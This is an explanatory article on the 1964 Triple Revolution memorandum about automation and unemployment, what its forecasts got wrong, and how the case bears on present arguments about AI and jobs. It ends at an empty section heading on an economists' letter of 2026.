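# The 1964 Triple Revolution Memorandum and Its Use in Arguments about AI

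## What did the Triple Revolution memorandum say, and who signed it?

"The Triple Revolution" is a memorandum that 35 writers, academics and activists addressed to President Lyndon B. Johnson in March 1964. The group, which called itself the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), argued that computer-controlled machines were breaking the link between jobs and incomes, and that the government should guarantee every family an income whether or not anyone in it worked. American unemployment fell over the next five years, and writers on artificial intelligence now cite the memorandum as a warning. The 2026 essay *The Cybernation Revolution*, for example, presents it as a cautionary tale for academics who focus on the wrong problem.

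Someone who doubts today's warnings about AI and jobs because the warning of 1964 failed is taking the outside view, which means predicting from how similar past cases turned out. Someone taking the inside view would instead predict from the details and causes of the case at hand. The past cases that a forecaster counts as similar are called the reference class, and the doubter is treating the memorandum as one of them. Whether it belongs there depends partly on what the committee wrote, which is more specific and odder than the usual one-line summary.

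### Where it came from

Donald Michael (1962) coined the memorandum's central word, "cybernation", in *Cybernation*, a report for the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions in Santa Barbara, California. He wanted to avoid writing "automation and computers" every time. The committee used the word for the combination of the computer with the self-regulating machine, which it said would need less and less human labour.

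Michael looked about twenty years ahead, and much of his evidence came from particular offices and factories. The Census Bureau had needed 4,100 statisticians for its tabulations in 1950 and fifty in 1960. Automatic lifts had displaced 40,000 operators in New York. He doubted that service work would absorb people displaced from factories, because the same machines threatened the jobs of shop clerks, bank tellers and middle managers. Within two decades, he thought, computers outside the laboratory would do original thinking as good as that expected of most middle-level staff. He still rejected a moratorium, because it would halt almost all new technology. His forecasts assumed steady arms spending and no great change in public goals. The Marxist writer Paul Mattick (1962) observed that such assumptions amounted to expecting the trends of the past ten years to continue. The *Cybernation* reviewer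 in Dissent was less calm, and thought the question would soon be whether industrial workers had any hours of work at all.

Michael did not sign the memorandum. Its remedy came from Robert Theobald, a consulting economist. He had already argued, in an essay that The Nation's *This Week in 'Nation' History* revisits, that no conceivable rate of growth would stop unemployment from rising. In *Cybernation and Human Rights*, published that August, Theobald (1964) distinguished automation from cybernation more sharply than Michael had. In his account, automation carried an engine block through a fixed series of machines, and its inflexibility limited how many people it could replace. Cybernation, which put a computer in charge of the machines, had no such limit. He cited an estimate that conventional work might eventually need only 10%, or even 2%, of the labour force.

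Several passages of Theobald's essay match the memorandum almost word for word. That fits *The Triple Revolution* in *Dissent*, which credits the text to Theobald, Gerard Piel (the publisher of *Scientific American*) and W. H. Ferry. Ferry was vice-president of the Fund for the Republic, the foundation that had created the Santa Barbara center, and he chaired the committee, according to *Manifesto on the Triple Revolution* (1964) in the Episcopal weekly *The Witness*.

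### The argument

The committee described three revolutions, in cybernation, weaponry and human rights. It said that nuclear weapons could now obliterate civilization but could no longer win a war, and that the demand for equal rights was worldwide, with the American civil rights movement as one part of it. The committee wrote mostly about cybernation and tied the other two revolutions to it. It argued that Black Americans were demanding jobs just as jobs were disappearing, even for white workers. It also argued that military and space spending was hiding the damage to employment. This spending made up 10% of national output and employed 6 to 8 million people directly and at least as many indirectly, so without it unemployment would be several times higher.

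"The Triple Revolution" argues that automation can set off a cycle of job losses and falling demand. Machines raise output while using less labour, but most people can claim a share of that output only by holding a job. A worker who loses that job to a machine falls back on unemployment insurance or relief and buys little beyond necessities. The goods these people would have bought are not made, so other workers lose their jobs and cut their own spending. Better machines cannot break the cycle because they do not supply the missing customers. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution concluded that the tie between income and employment had become the main brake on production, and that society should therefore give people an income without requiring work in return.

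The committee fairly stated the reply of mainstream economists, who argued that there was plenty for everyone to do because people still lacked schools, roads, decent cities and clean water, and billions abroad lacked far more. In their view, governments could use standard techniques to raise total spending as far as they liked. The committee agreed that these needs existed but denied that the industrial system had any adequate mechanism for turning them into purchases, and it pointed to Congress, which had blocked or delayed even modest measures.

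This is the weakest point in the argument, because reluctance to spend shows that nobody had tried the standard remedy very hard, not that it would fail. The committee estimated that national output had to grow by $30 billion a year to stop unemployment from rising, and by a further $40 to $60 billion to bring it down to an acceptable level. Those were large sums in 1964, but by giving them the committee conceded that some amount of spending would work.

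### The figures

Output per man-hour had risen by an average of more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than both the postwar average and the longer historical average. The committee dated the first visible upsurge of cybernation to 1960, so the trend it described covered three years. It added that a durable machine might now cost as little as a third of the yearly wage of the worker it replaced.

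Official unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5% since the start of the decade, with rates of about 15% among teenagers and about 30% among Black teenagers. The official count was 4 million unemployed, but the committee estimated that over 8 million people wanted work and had none. It said the official count missed many people who had given up looking. The official rate did leave such people out, but the committee did not show how it reached 8 million. When Theobald repeated the estimate in August, the only count of discouraged workers he gave was Labor Secretary Willard Wirtz's figure of at least 350,000 young men.

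The committee and Theobald both discounted good news about unemployment. The committee said the official rate was steady because people had given up looking for work, and Theobald gave the same explanation for its fall to 5.1% by August.

Of 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, the committee credited only about 200,000 to private industry "through its own efforts". This figure is narrower than a count of all new private-sector jobs. Well over half of the new jobs were in the public sector, mostly in teaching, but that could still leave well over a million that were neither public nor, in the committee's view, created by private industry's own efforts. Presumably these depended on government money in some way, but the committee did not explain how it decided which jobs to credit to private industry.

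### What it forecast

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution declined to describe the exact pace of change and put no dates on its predictions. It did insist that the problem was not one for three or four generations hence. Five of its forecasts did not depend on whether Washington took its advice:

- Output per man-hour would rise faster still "from now on".
- Creating enough extra demand to employ everyone would become harder each year.
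- Black unemployment would not drop substantially.
- There would be no significant job creation in the private sector "in coming years".
- Events would force the government, "in the very near future", into measures far more radical than any then under discussion.

The forecast about private jobs depended on cybernation proving as effective in certain service industries as "many authorities" expected. The committee expressed no doubt that it would.

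In the covering letter, the signers also predicted that the nation would be "thrown into unprecedented economic and social disorder" if the government did not adopt policies such as those in the memorandum. This prediction could be tested only if the government did not follow the advice, while the five forecasts in the list could fail under any policy.

### What it wanted done

The committee first asked for an "unqualified commitment" to provide every individual and family with an adequate income as a matter of right, replacing the existing patchwork of unemployment insurance and relief. It did not specify an amount or estimate the cost.

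The memorandum was much more concrete about the transition. It proposed federal programmes to train an extra 100,000 teachers a year, 700,000 to 1 million new low-cost homes a year, new transit systems, coal-fired public power in distressed areas, and a tax system that redistributed income. It also proposed spending at least $2 billion a year on public works, which the committee estimated would create 150,000 to 200,000 jobs per billion. The minimum programme would therefore have employed 300,000 to 400,000 people, at most a twentieth of the 8 million the committee believed were out of work. The committee knew this and wrote that it would be deceptive to present such spending as a route to full employment.

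In a footnote, two signers, Theobald and the Detroit car worker James Boggs, argued that the listed proposals suited the old economy of scarcity better than the transition to abundance. They expected machines to fill the new openings for ordinary work too, and thought people should move towards new forms of "work" and "leisure".

The committee warned about automation but wanted more of it, and disagreed with authorities who would hold back technical change to give industry time to adapt. It called for the "planned expansion of cybernation", and for new planning agencies, under democratic control at every level of government, to stimulate it. The committee was still willing to slow the process to minimize hardship, and its transition programme called for the government to use its licensing power to regulate the speed and direction of cybernation.

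### Who signed it

The covering letter has 26 names under it, and the list at the back of the printed pamphlet has 34. The lawyer and writer David Bazelon is the only person named under the letter but not in the list, which brings the total to 35.

Few of the signers were economists. The printed list describes only Theobald, Robert Heilbroner and Gunnar Myrdal that way, though Dissent also gave the title to Ben Seligman, who directed research for a shop workers' union. Alice Mary Hilton and Louis Fein were consultants on automation or computers. The others included the historian H. Stuart Hughes, the socialist leader Norman Thomas, the civil rights organizer Bayard Rustin, a retired brigadier general, and Todd Gitlin and Tom Hayden of Students for a Democratic Society. The list describes the chemist Linus Pauling as a Nobel peace laureate and a consultant to the Santa Barbara center.

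The signatories had less authority on how labour markets work than their fame suggests. *The Cybernation Revolution* introduces Myrdal as a Nobel Prize-winning economist, but he won the prize in 1974, ten years after he signed. He also signed with a printed reservation that he was in broad agreement with the statement "though not entirely so".

### How people received it

Lee C. White, an assistant special counsel, replied for the White House on 6 April 1964. He thanked Ferry, pointed to the War on Poverty and the President's request for a commission on technological change, and promised "thoughtful consideration", but did not mention a guaranteed income.

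The press was more interested. About a year later, a hostile critic in the conservative journal *Modern Age* said that over five hundred newspapers and magazines had covered the memorandum. The critic called much of it fantasy and summarized it as describing a tenth of the population producing everything the nation needed. That fraction resembles Theobald's estimate but does not appear in the memorandum. Students also discussed it. Jeffrey Goodman (1964), in *The 'Triple Revolution'*, examined the proposals as part of a series in the *Michigan Daily*, published in Ann Arbor, where Gitlin and Hayden both lived.

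Monthly Review's Marxist response, *Beyond Automation* (1964), accepted the memorandum's diagnosis and agreed that the transition called for income rather than jobs. But it predicted that any planning agency, however democratic on paper, would serve the capitalist class. It also identified a problem for socialists, because a revolution that abolished industrial labour would abolish the working class on which they had pinned their hopes.

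The memorandum's most famous echo came four years later, in Martin Luther King's last Sunday sermon, *Remaining Awake Through a Great Revolution*. On 31 March 1968, he told the congregation of Washington's National Cathedral that the world was living through "a triple revolution", and listed technology, weaponry and human rights in the same order as the committee. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) recounts that his host, Dean Francis Sayre, had once said that automation worried him more than nuclear war. King himself emphasized poverty. He said that a man "merely exists" without "a job or an income", and argued that the country now had the techniques and resources to end poverty and that the question was whether it had the will.

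## Which of its predictions failed, and why?

The memorandum's forecasts about jobs failed within five years. By 1969 unemployment had fallen to 3.5%, its lowest annual rate since 1953, and Black unemployment had fallen by about a third. Its warnings about politics and public order are harder to judge.

### The forecasts and the outcomes

The overall unemployment rates in the table below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Where can I find the unemployment rate for previous years?* The 1969 rate for Black workers comes from the George W. Bush administration's *Economic Report of the President* (2007), which combines them with other non-white groups as "Black and other". That series starts in 1965, so the 1964 rate is for nonwhite workers and comes from the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress' *Technology and the American Economy* (1966). The other figures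 also come from official series.

| Claim in the memorandum or its covering letter | What happened, 1964 to 1969 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Creating enough demand to employ everyone would get harder each year | Unemployment fell from 5.2% to 3.5% | Failed |
| Black unemployment would not drop substantially | It fell from 9.8% to 6.4% | Failed |
| There would be no significant job creation in the private sector | Hours worked in the private economy rose 10% | Failed |
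| Output per man-hour would rise faster still | Growth averaged 3.9% a year in 1960–63, 3.8% in 1963–66 and 2.0% in 1966–69 | Failed |
| Ever more people were giving up on work for good | Participation slipped from about 97% to 96% among men aged 25 to 54, and rose from about 39% to 43% among women | Held slightly for men, failed overall |
| A permanent class of poor and jobless people was forming | The poverty rate fell from 19% to 12% | Mostly failed |
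| Events would soon force far more radical public measures | Congress passed Medicare and anti-poverty programmes, but no guaranteed income | Too vague to score |
| Unprecedented disorder would follow if the government did not adopt such policies | The government adopted some of them, and riots broke out in many cities | Too vague to score |

The number of private jobs grew somewhat faster than the 10% rise in hours, because the average worker's hours were gradually falling. In manufacturing, where the committee thought machines had already done much of their damage, hours rose 16%.

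The committee was partly right about Black unemployment. It had observed that the Black rate was regularly more than twice the white rate, and this was still true in 1969, when the rates were 6.4% and 3.1%. Black teenagers gained little from the boom. In 1969, the unemployment rates for teenagers in the "Black and other" labour force were 21% for boys and 28% for girls, only slightly lower than in 1965.

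The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution attributed the steady unemployment rate to discouraged workers, whose decision to stop looking for jobs it called "largely irreversible". If workers giving up had also explained the later fall in unemployment, the share of adults in the labour force should have shrunk. Instead, it grew because women were joining. That growth does not show that discouraged men came back, and the small decline in participation among men in their prime working years continued for decades.

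The covering letter warned of disorder if the government did not adopt the committee's programme. The government went part of the way, with the Job Corps, the Neighborhood Youth Corps and more money for schools. Riots then broke out in the Watts district of Los Angeles in 1965, in Newark and Detroit in 1967, and in more than a hundred cities after King's murder in 1968. A reader of the letter would have been less surprised by these riots than most people were.

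But the committee expected the disorder to come from machines destroying jobs, and the riots came while unemployment was falling. Detroit fits that explanation badly, because unemployment there was already below the national average, as the sociologist Daniel Bell noted in The New York Review of Books in August 1965. Unemployment can still be much higher in some neighborhoods and age groups than across a city, and the committee had pointed out that teenage unemployment in some ghettos exceeded 50%. It was right that many Black Americans were angry and short of work, but it blamed automation too much.

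### Too little spending, or the wrong workers?

After the Korean War, each recovery left unemployment higher than the one before. Some people blamed structural unemployment, joblessness that persists because workers do not fit the available jobs, even when total spending is high. Most leading academic economists blamed weak aggregate demand, meaning too little total spending on goods and services.

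The committee made a structural argument when it wrote that machines were improving too fast for many people to keep up. It cited Labor Secretary Wirtz's remark that new machines had, on average, skills equivalent to a high-school diploma, when up to 30% of students were expected to drop out. Ben Seligman, one of the signers, made a similar argument in Commentary's *Automation and the State*, citing a government estimate that technology had eliminated over a million manufacturing jobs between 1953 and 1959. Some conservatives also liked the structural explanation because, as Bell pointed out, the government had no reason to run deficits if the unemployed only needed training.

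The committee did not belong wholly to the structural camp, since its cycle of job losses also depended on falling demand.

A boom can help decide between the two explanations. If machines had made less-educated people unemployable, extra spending should have produced shortages of skilled workers while the unskilled stayed jobless. If weak demand was the cause, employers should have hired progressively less-educated workers as spending rose. In 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6% to 5.9% among workers with eight years of schooling or less, from 4.8% to 4.1% among those who had only finished high school, and from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates. The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress took this as evidence for the demand explanation.

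Robert Solow, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had reached the same view in lectures in 1964. He reasoned that structural change should have hit some regions and occupations much harder than others. In Bell's summary, Solow found that regional differences in unemployment had not widened between 1950 and 1960, and that the distribution of unemployment across occupations and industries had not shifted either. This was good evidence against a new structural problem but weaker evidence against an old one, since unskilled workers could have been at the same disadvantage throughout.

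### How much growth was enough?

National output equals output per hour, multiplied by hours per worker, multiplied by the number of people working. To keep the unemployment rate steady, therefore:

**required output growth ≈ productivity growth + labour-force growth − the rate at which hours per worker fall**

The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress expected productivity to grow by about 2.8% a year after 1965 and the labour force by 1.9%, while hours continued to fall slowly. If hours fell at their past rate of 0.3 to 0.4% a year, output had to grow by about 4.3% a year to stop unemployment from rising.

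Slow growth was enough to explain the rise in unemployment between 1953 and 1960, without a sudden leap in technology. Output grew by 2.4% a year, and the commissioners calculated that another 0.4 points a year would have kept unemployment steady. Over seven years that shortfall comes to 2.8 points, close to the 2.6-point rise in unemployment, from 2.9% to 5.5%.

The committee's own threshold of $30 billion a year supports the same conclusion. It was 4.9% of national output in 1963, which was $617 billion according to the data handout *Post War US Economy*. That percentage is close to the sum of the 3.5% productivity growth the committee reported and labour-force growth of about 1.5%.

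The economy then grew faster than this for three years. Output rose by $46 billion in 1964, $56 billion in 1965 and $69 billion in 1966. Some of that was inflation, but private output also rose by 5.8%, 6.6% and 6.4% in constant prices. The committee was roughly right about the threshold but wrong to assume that the country would struggle to reach it.

"The Triple Revolution" also drew too strong a conclusion from three years of fast productivity growth, which began with the recovery of 1961. Output per hour often jumps when an economy leaves a recession, because firms make fuller use of the plant and staff they already have. It rose 8% in 1950 and 4% in 1955, both years of recovery.

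### What the 1966 Commission concluded

Congress created the Commission in August 1964 to study the effects of technological change over the coming decade. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books noted that only two of its fourteen members were economists. Solow was one of the two, and Bell was also a member, so the Commission's report was not an independent check on their earlier arguments.

The members reported in February 1966 that faster technical progress had not caused the high unemployment of the previous decade. They blamed weak growth in demand and called the unemployment "the consequence of passive public policy". In their view, technology decided which workers lost their jobs, while total spending mostly decided how many people were out of work and for how long. They wrote that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". A machine can make a particular job unnecessary while other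 useful work remains, and whether employers hire people to do that work depends on spending.

The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress also saw problems. It called the displacement of farm workers the most profound of all. Farm employment fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, and the commission wrote that many of those who left had exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto.

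They disagreed with the committee's diagnosis more than with its remedies. They wanted the government to spend an initial $2 billion on about 500,000 public-service jobs for people who could not find other work. They also recommended a floor under family incomes and asked Congress to study a negative income tax, in which the Treasury pays people whose incomes fall below a set level. The blog Conversable Economist says such recommendations now sound fairly extreme.

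Both groups wanted an income floor, but for different reasons. Unlike the committee, the commissioners thought nearly everyone should earn a living, and they wanted the floor mainly for people who could not or should not work. They argued that rising productivity had made the country rich enough to afford it.

### What the machines could do

Critics at the time also doubted that the machines were as capable as the committee supposed. Bell quoted the journalist Charles Silberman, who reported in *Fortune* in January 1965 that, ten years after computers came into use, no major American industry had a fully automated process. Bell also cited a Labor Department study of the 36 largest industries, which found computerization unlikely in 16 of them over the next decade. Another six could use computers only in their offices. The other 14 might use them to control production, and eight of those were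 already highly mechanized.

The effect on office jobs was also small. The federal government used computers heavily, yet a survey of 1,325,000 employees in ten agencies found that computers had displaced only 1,628 in three years. Most moved to another post at the same level, and no more than 2% of the 1,628 lost their jobs. Bell attributed this to the government's expansion, which let it use fewer people for each task and still need them all.

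Striking examples of automation could mislead people about how many jobs machines were replacing. Daniel Akst's *Automation Anxiety* describes a 1963 photograph in *Life* of a machine tool called the Milwaukee-Matic, surrounded by the 18 workers it could replace. There were 180 of these machines in the country, so they would have replaced 3,240 people if each had replaced 18. The first industrial robot, the Unimate, began operating at a General Motors plant in 1961, but manufacturers had plenty of labour and, according to *The American Interest*, were reluctant to buy a costly and unproven machine.

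Bell relied heavily on productivity figures to argue that technology was not speeding up much. A correspondent of The New York Review of Books objected that economists had not yet worked out how to measure technological change. The objection is fair for broad claims about the pace of invention, but it matters less for jobs, because a machine that lets a firm make the same goods with less labour raises output per hour.

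One critic, Herbert Simon, was a pioneer of artificial intelligence who later won the Nobel Prize in economics. In 1956 he had predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. He nonetheless dismissed fears of mass unemployment, and in *The Automation Bogy*, published in Dissent, he listed Michael and three of the memorandum's signers, Hilton, Heilbroner and Seligman, among the "criers of alarm".

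Simon and Heilbroner disagreed about whether people would ever have enough. Simon had suggested that the average family would earn $28,000 a year, in 1966 dollars, after the turn of the century. Heilbroner thought demand must hit a ceiling at some such level of income, unless the economy became "a collective vomitorium". According to Akst, Simon replied dryly that people could find reasonable ways to spend the money, given a little warning. Average incomes fell far short of Simon's figure, so whether there is such a ceiling remains an open question, but Americans in the 1960s were clearly nowhere near it.

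### Did the Vietnam War rescue the economy?

A defender of the memorandum could argue that its forecast would have come true without the Vietnam War, which The American Interest credits with bringing unemployment down to 3.4%. The dates support this explanation only for the second half of the decline in unemployment. The shares and output figures below are from *Post War US Economy*.

| Year | Unemployment | Defence spending as a share of output | National output |
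|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 5.7% | 10.1% | $617 billion |
| 1964 | 5.2% | 9.2% | $663 billion |
| 1965 | 4.5% | 8.6% | $719 billion |
| 1966 | 3.8% | 9.3% | $788 billion |
| 1967 | 3.8% | 10.3% | $834 billion |
| 1968 | 3.6% | 10.1% | $911 billion |
| 1969 | 3.5% | 9.4% | $982 billion |

Congress cut taxes in early 1964. Johnson sent the first combat troops to Vietnam in March 1965 and announced a large build-up that July. Unemployment fell by 1.2 points between 1963 and 1965, more than half of its total fall between 1963 and 1969. Defence spending was about $62 billion in both 1963 and 1965, while national output grew by $102 billion. This timing is consistent with the tax cut reducing unemployment, but the economy had been recovering since 1961, so the timing alone cannot establish how much the cut contributed.

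After that, the Vietnam War did help lower unemployment. Defence spending rose by about $30 billion between 1965 and 1969, and the draft took young men out of the civilian labour force. Without the war, unemployment might well have settled nearer 4% or 4.5%, still below the 5.5% that the committee regarded as misleadingly low.

War spending is also a poor defence of the committee's theory. If machines had made millions of people unemployable, military orders could not have made them employable again. Bell quoted an economist who, before the build-up had taken effect, essentially asked whether anyone believed that another war like Korea would leave the country with unemployment.

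The objection is stronger as a political claim, that the government could perhaps always have created enough demand but would do so only for a war. The early 1970s lend this some support, when defence spending fell to 7.5% of output by 1972 and unemployment rose to 5.6%. The commissioners had published employment projections that assumed 3% unemployment in 1975, because they expected the public and its officials not to let demand grow slowly again. According to the George W. Bush administration, the actual rate was 8.5%, and 14.8% among Black workers. The critics of 1966 were right about the cause of the earlier unemployment but too confident that governments would keep fixing it, especially once inflation took hold.

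In the long run, the committee was wrong to think that unemployment would multiply without the heavy military and space spending of the time. After the Cold War, defence spending fell to under 4% of output by 2000. Unemployment also fell, from 7.5% in 1992 to 4.0% in 2000, and Black unemployment fell from 14.2% to 7.6%.

### Illusory or premature?

Bell returned to the subject in *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* (1973) and judged that the revolution had "quickly proved to be illusory". He wrote that productivity had not jumped spectacularly and that people had greatly exaggerated a momentary innovation.

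The software entrepreneur Martin Ford argued in *Rise of the Robots* (2015) that the memorandum's forecast was premature. He described the 1960s as part of a golden age, when wages rose along with productivity. Beginning in the 1970s and 1980s, by his account, wages stagnated, workers' share of national income fell, recoveries produced fewer jobs, and middle-class work gave way to a few well-paid jobs and many poor ones. He thought information technology was partly responsible and would contribute more to these changes.

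Scott Winship's *For the Last Time, Robots Do NOT Cause Unemployment* (Brookings, 2013) had already presented evidence against this. Between 1964 and 2007, the median working-age man's earnings rose by about a third, mostly in the 1960s, and median household income rose by about 75%. Women's median earnings more than doubled after 1969. Unemployment in 2007 was no higher than 5%, even counting people too discouraged to look for work, although the fastest computer had become a billion times faster.

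Winship's figures are strong evidence against the idea that the committee's forecast came true slowly, since the country did not run short of jobs as computers improved over four decades. The figures are less encouraging for men, whose earnings he says rose only modestly after 1969. Akst cites the economists Michael Greenstone and Adam Looney, who found that the median earnings of men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28% between 1969 and 2009, and by 66% among men without a high-school diploma. The period they studied ends in a deep recession, which accounts for some of the difference from Winship's findings. The share of men outside the labour force also tripled between 1960 and 2009, to 18%, partly because more retired early. Akst attributes the job losses to some combination of trade and technology.

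These losses came closest to what the committee had feared for people with little schooling. But Ford's defence changes the committee's prediction. The committee warned of joblessness in its own time, whereas most of Ford's trends concern who gained from a growing economy. Calling a forecast premature without giving a date by which it should come true also makes it almost impossible to prove wrong.

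## What does its failure show about AI and jobs?

Most writers who cite the memorandum today use it to argue that AI will not cause mass unemployment either. Their reasons differ, and better machines would weaken some more than others.

### How writers use the case

In *Dancing with Robots*, a report for the think tank Third Way, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane (2013) cited the memorandum to show that fears about computers and jobs were hardly new, and then explained what the committee had missed. Hern (2013), in *The new industrial revolution*, quotes their description of computers as "fast, accurate, and fairly rigid", whereas human brains are slower and make mistakes but are very flexible. Levy and Murnane expected people to move towards solving problems that have no standard procedure, and towards finding, interpreting and communicating new information. Their reply to the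 committee holds only if they are right about what computers cannot do.

In *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), Timothy Taylor, the economist who writes the blog Conversable Economist, observed that fears of machines taking jobs had been erupting for more than 200 years. When he brings up the 1960s, people usually answer that today's technology is completely different. Taylor thinks this misses the point, because his argument rests on how an economy and its workers adjust to new machines, not on the limits of the machines. The American economy has adjusted for decades without a steady rise in unemployment, though the adjustment was painful for some industries and places. He accepts that the next change could be unlike all the others but is wary of anyone who says it will be.

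The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, makes the argument in *A Brief History of Our Allegedly Doomed Technological Future*. The piece presents alarming quotations as if they were recent, then gives their dates: Labor Secretary James Davis in 1927, President Kennedy in 1962, the committee in 1964 and the economist Wassily Leontief in 1983. Hern does the same with a paragraph of the memorandum. Readers can mistake the old warnings for new ones because the wording has hardly changed, even though the machines have changed a great deal.

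Andrew Hall is less sure what to conclude. In *The Cybernation Revolution*, he calls the experts of 1964 "SUPER wrong" and compares their mistake to *The Population Bomb*, the 1968 book that predicted mass famine. But he also says this time really could be different, because AI coding agents let people casually build things that were unthinkable a year earlier.

James Pethokoukis (2024), in *The AI Revolution*, traced the automation fears of the 2010s partly to the slow fall in unemployment after the financial crisis. *The 1960s Automation Freak-Out* (Pethokoukis, November 2026) describes fears spiking again while unemployment is low, and suggests that history may hold a lesson for the worriers. The parallel with 1964 is loose. Official unemployment had then been high for years, and the committee blamed machines for joblessness that mostly came from weak demand. People who worry about AI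 in 2026 are mainly predicting joblessness that has not yet appeared, so even if they are wrong, they are not making quite the same mistake.

The Washington Times (2026) draws the boldest conclusion. It cites the warning by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could push unemployment to 10% to 20% within five years, and declares such predictions "refuted by history". Amodei gave that warning in 2025, so it cannot be refuted until around 2030, although the failure of earlier predictions can make it less likely.

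### How much past failures count

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People have repeatedly warned that machines would soon cause lasting mass unemployment.
2. Those warnings were wrong.
3. Today's warnings about AI resemble them in the respects that decide whether such warnings come true.
4. So today's warnings are probably wrong too.

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn a run of past failures into a probability. It assumes that each case has the same unknown chance of success, that the cases are independent, and that before seeing any of them every value of that chance was equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* cases, the probability that the next one succeeds is:

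**(s + 1) / (n + 2)**

ITIF's four dated alarms, none of which proved correct, give an estimate of 1/6, or about 17%. But Kennedy in 1962 and the committee in 1964 were reacting to the same machines and the same unemployment. Counting them as one episode leaves three failures and raises the estimate to 1/5, or 20%.

The answer changes more if we count years instead of alarms. If we count 200 years without lasting mass unemployment from machines, then under Laplace's assumptions the chance of ten more such years is (200 + 1) / (200 + 10 + 1), or about 95%. That leaves about a 5% chance of lasting mass unemployment from machines beginning in those ten years. The rule doesn't determine which count to use.

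The cases are also harder to judge than the list suggests. Davis asked in 1927 whether machinery would leave the country with "chronic and increasing unemployment", and the Great Depression began two years later. He would look right to someone who checked only the unemployment figures, but few economists blame machines for the Depression. Kennedy called it a major challenge to maintain full employment while automation was replacing workers, but he did not predict mass unemployment. Leontief gave his forecast 30 to 40 years, so nobody could fully judge it until 2023.

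Expert warnings might still be evidence that something is wrong. Bayes' rule says how far such evidence should move a belief, by comparing how often it appears when the danger is real and when it is not:

**P(danger | letter) = P(letter | danger) × P(danger) / P(letter)**

In a hypothetical example, a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause mass unemployment, then sees an alarming letter from experts. If such letters appear in 90% of cases where the danger is real and 10% of cases where it is not, the reader's estimate rises to about 69% (0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08)). If the 90% figure stays the same but letters also appear in 50% of cases where the danger is not real, the estimate rises only to about 31% (0.18 / (0.18 + 0.40)).

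The starting figure has to be the reader's belief before any alarm. Laplace's rule also gives 1/5, but that figure is for cases in which somebody raised an alarm, so using it here would count the alarm twice.

The memorandum shows that eminent people can sign an alarming letter when the danger is not real, or at least not close. A reader who thought this almost never happened should trust such letters less. But one case is not enough to tell whether the false-alarm rate is 10% or 50%, especially since nobody records the years in which experts considered writing a letter and decided against it.

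### If machines could do nearly all the work

The main objection is to the third premise. Past machines left people other tasks to do, but a system that could do nearly everything more cheaply might not.

Scott Alexander set out both sides of the argument in *Technological Unemployment* (2018). He wrote that people have predicted technological unemployment since the Luddites and that it has never come true, because machines either made workers more productive or pushed them into other industries. Then he imagined a cheap, perfect android that could do every job better than a person. No employer would have a reason to hire a human, so displaced workers could not change jobs as stable boys had when they became car mechanics. Horses stayed useful through centuries of improvements in carts, ploughs and roads, but they had no new jobs to move into once engines could do most of their work for less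 than the cost of keeping them.

Economists' standard reply is comparative advantage. Even if a machine is better than people at everything, using it for one job means not using it for another, so owners earn more by putting machines where their lead is greatest and leaving the rest to people. Suppose that in an hour a robot can either assemble $100 worth of electronics or clean two rooms, and a person can clean one room. If robots are scarce, their owners will keep them assembling electronics and pay people to clean.

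The reply depends on that scarcity. If anyone can run another robot for $1 an hour, and it cleans two rooms in that time, a person who cleans one room an hour can earn no more than 50 cents an hour. Comparative advantage means that people will have something useful to do, but not that the work will pay enough to live on. Something roughly like this happened to horses, which could still do useful work but not enough to cover the cost of their keep.

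Economists also point to services that customers want from a person. Parents may prefer a human teacher, and concert-goers may want to watch a human pianist even if a machine plays better. Cheap machines would also leave people who still had an income with more to spend on these services. This demand could sustain a lot of work, but nobody knows how much, and that work would have to support people who had lost every other kind of job. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution similarly named teaching and learning, which "relate people to people rather than people to things", as the first activities to expand.

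Dean Baker (2026), in *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom*, gives a more practical answer. American productivity grew by about 3% a year from 1947 to 1973, which raised wages rather than causing mass unemployment. Baker credits institutions such as unions, which covered about a third of private-sector workers in the 1950s and 1960s and cover just over 6% now. If AI does bring a boom, he would also shorten the working week, since 150 million jobs of 40 hours contain as much work as 300 million jobs of 20 hours. That is a good plan if AI makes workers much more productive, but it would not help against Alexander's android, because employers would not want to hire people for even 20 hours.

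So a lot depends on whether machines approach that point gradually or suddenly. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that they will do so gradually. In *Reason*, he recalled leaving graduate school in physics in the 1980s to work on AI, caught up in a similar wave of concern. In *This Time Isn't Different*, which *We Remain A Very Long Way From Being Able To Automate All Jobs* quotes at length, he responded to commentators who thought cheaper hardware, better algorithms and more data made this boom different. He wrote that most earlier booms had also had these advantages, and machines had still displaced workers at a slow and fairly steady rate.

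Hanson's explanation is that jobs differ enormously in how good a machine must be to do them. If the required quality is spread evenly over twenty powers of ten, each tenfold improvement in machines displaces only another 5% of jobs. But if many jobs need machines of about the same quality, displacement will be slow until machines reach that level and then speed up abruptly. In reply to Hanson, Econlib (2011) similarly argued that a long S-curve can look like a straight line to someone near the bottom of it. The past record is consistent with both patterns.

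Hall cites an impressive demonstration as evidence that this time is different, but Hanson says people found such demonstrations convincing in earlier booms too. Systematic forecasts are better evidence. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do have often been too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median expert expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, around 2030. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting world events, expected it around 2035. AI companies announced gold-medal-level results in July 2025.

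That result counts against Levy and Murnane's description of computers as rigid and weakens the comparison with the 1960s, when the committee overestimated its machines. But those forecasts were about what AI could do, not about unemployment. Forecasts about jobs have often overestimated the losses, and a forecaster can make that mistake even while underestimating what AI will be able to do. The economics writer Noah Smith, in his July 2026 essay *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted the end of human radiologists within a few years, and that hiring and pay for radiologists then boomed.

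### The economists' letter of 2026

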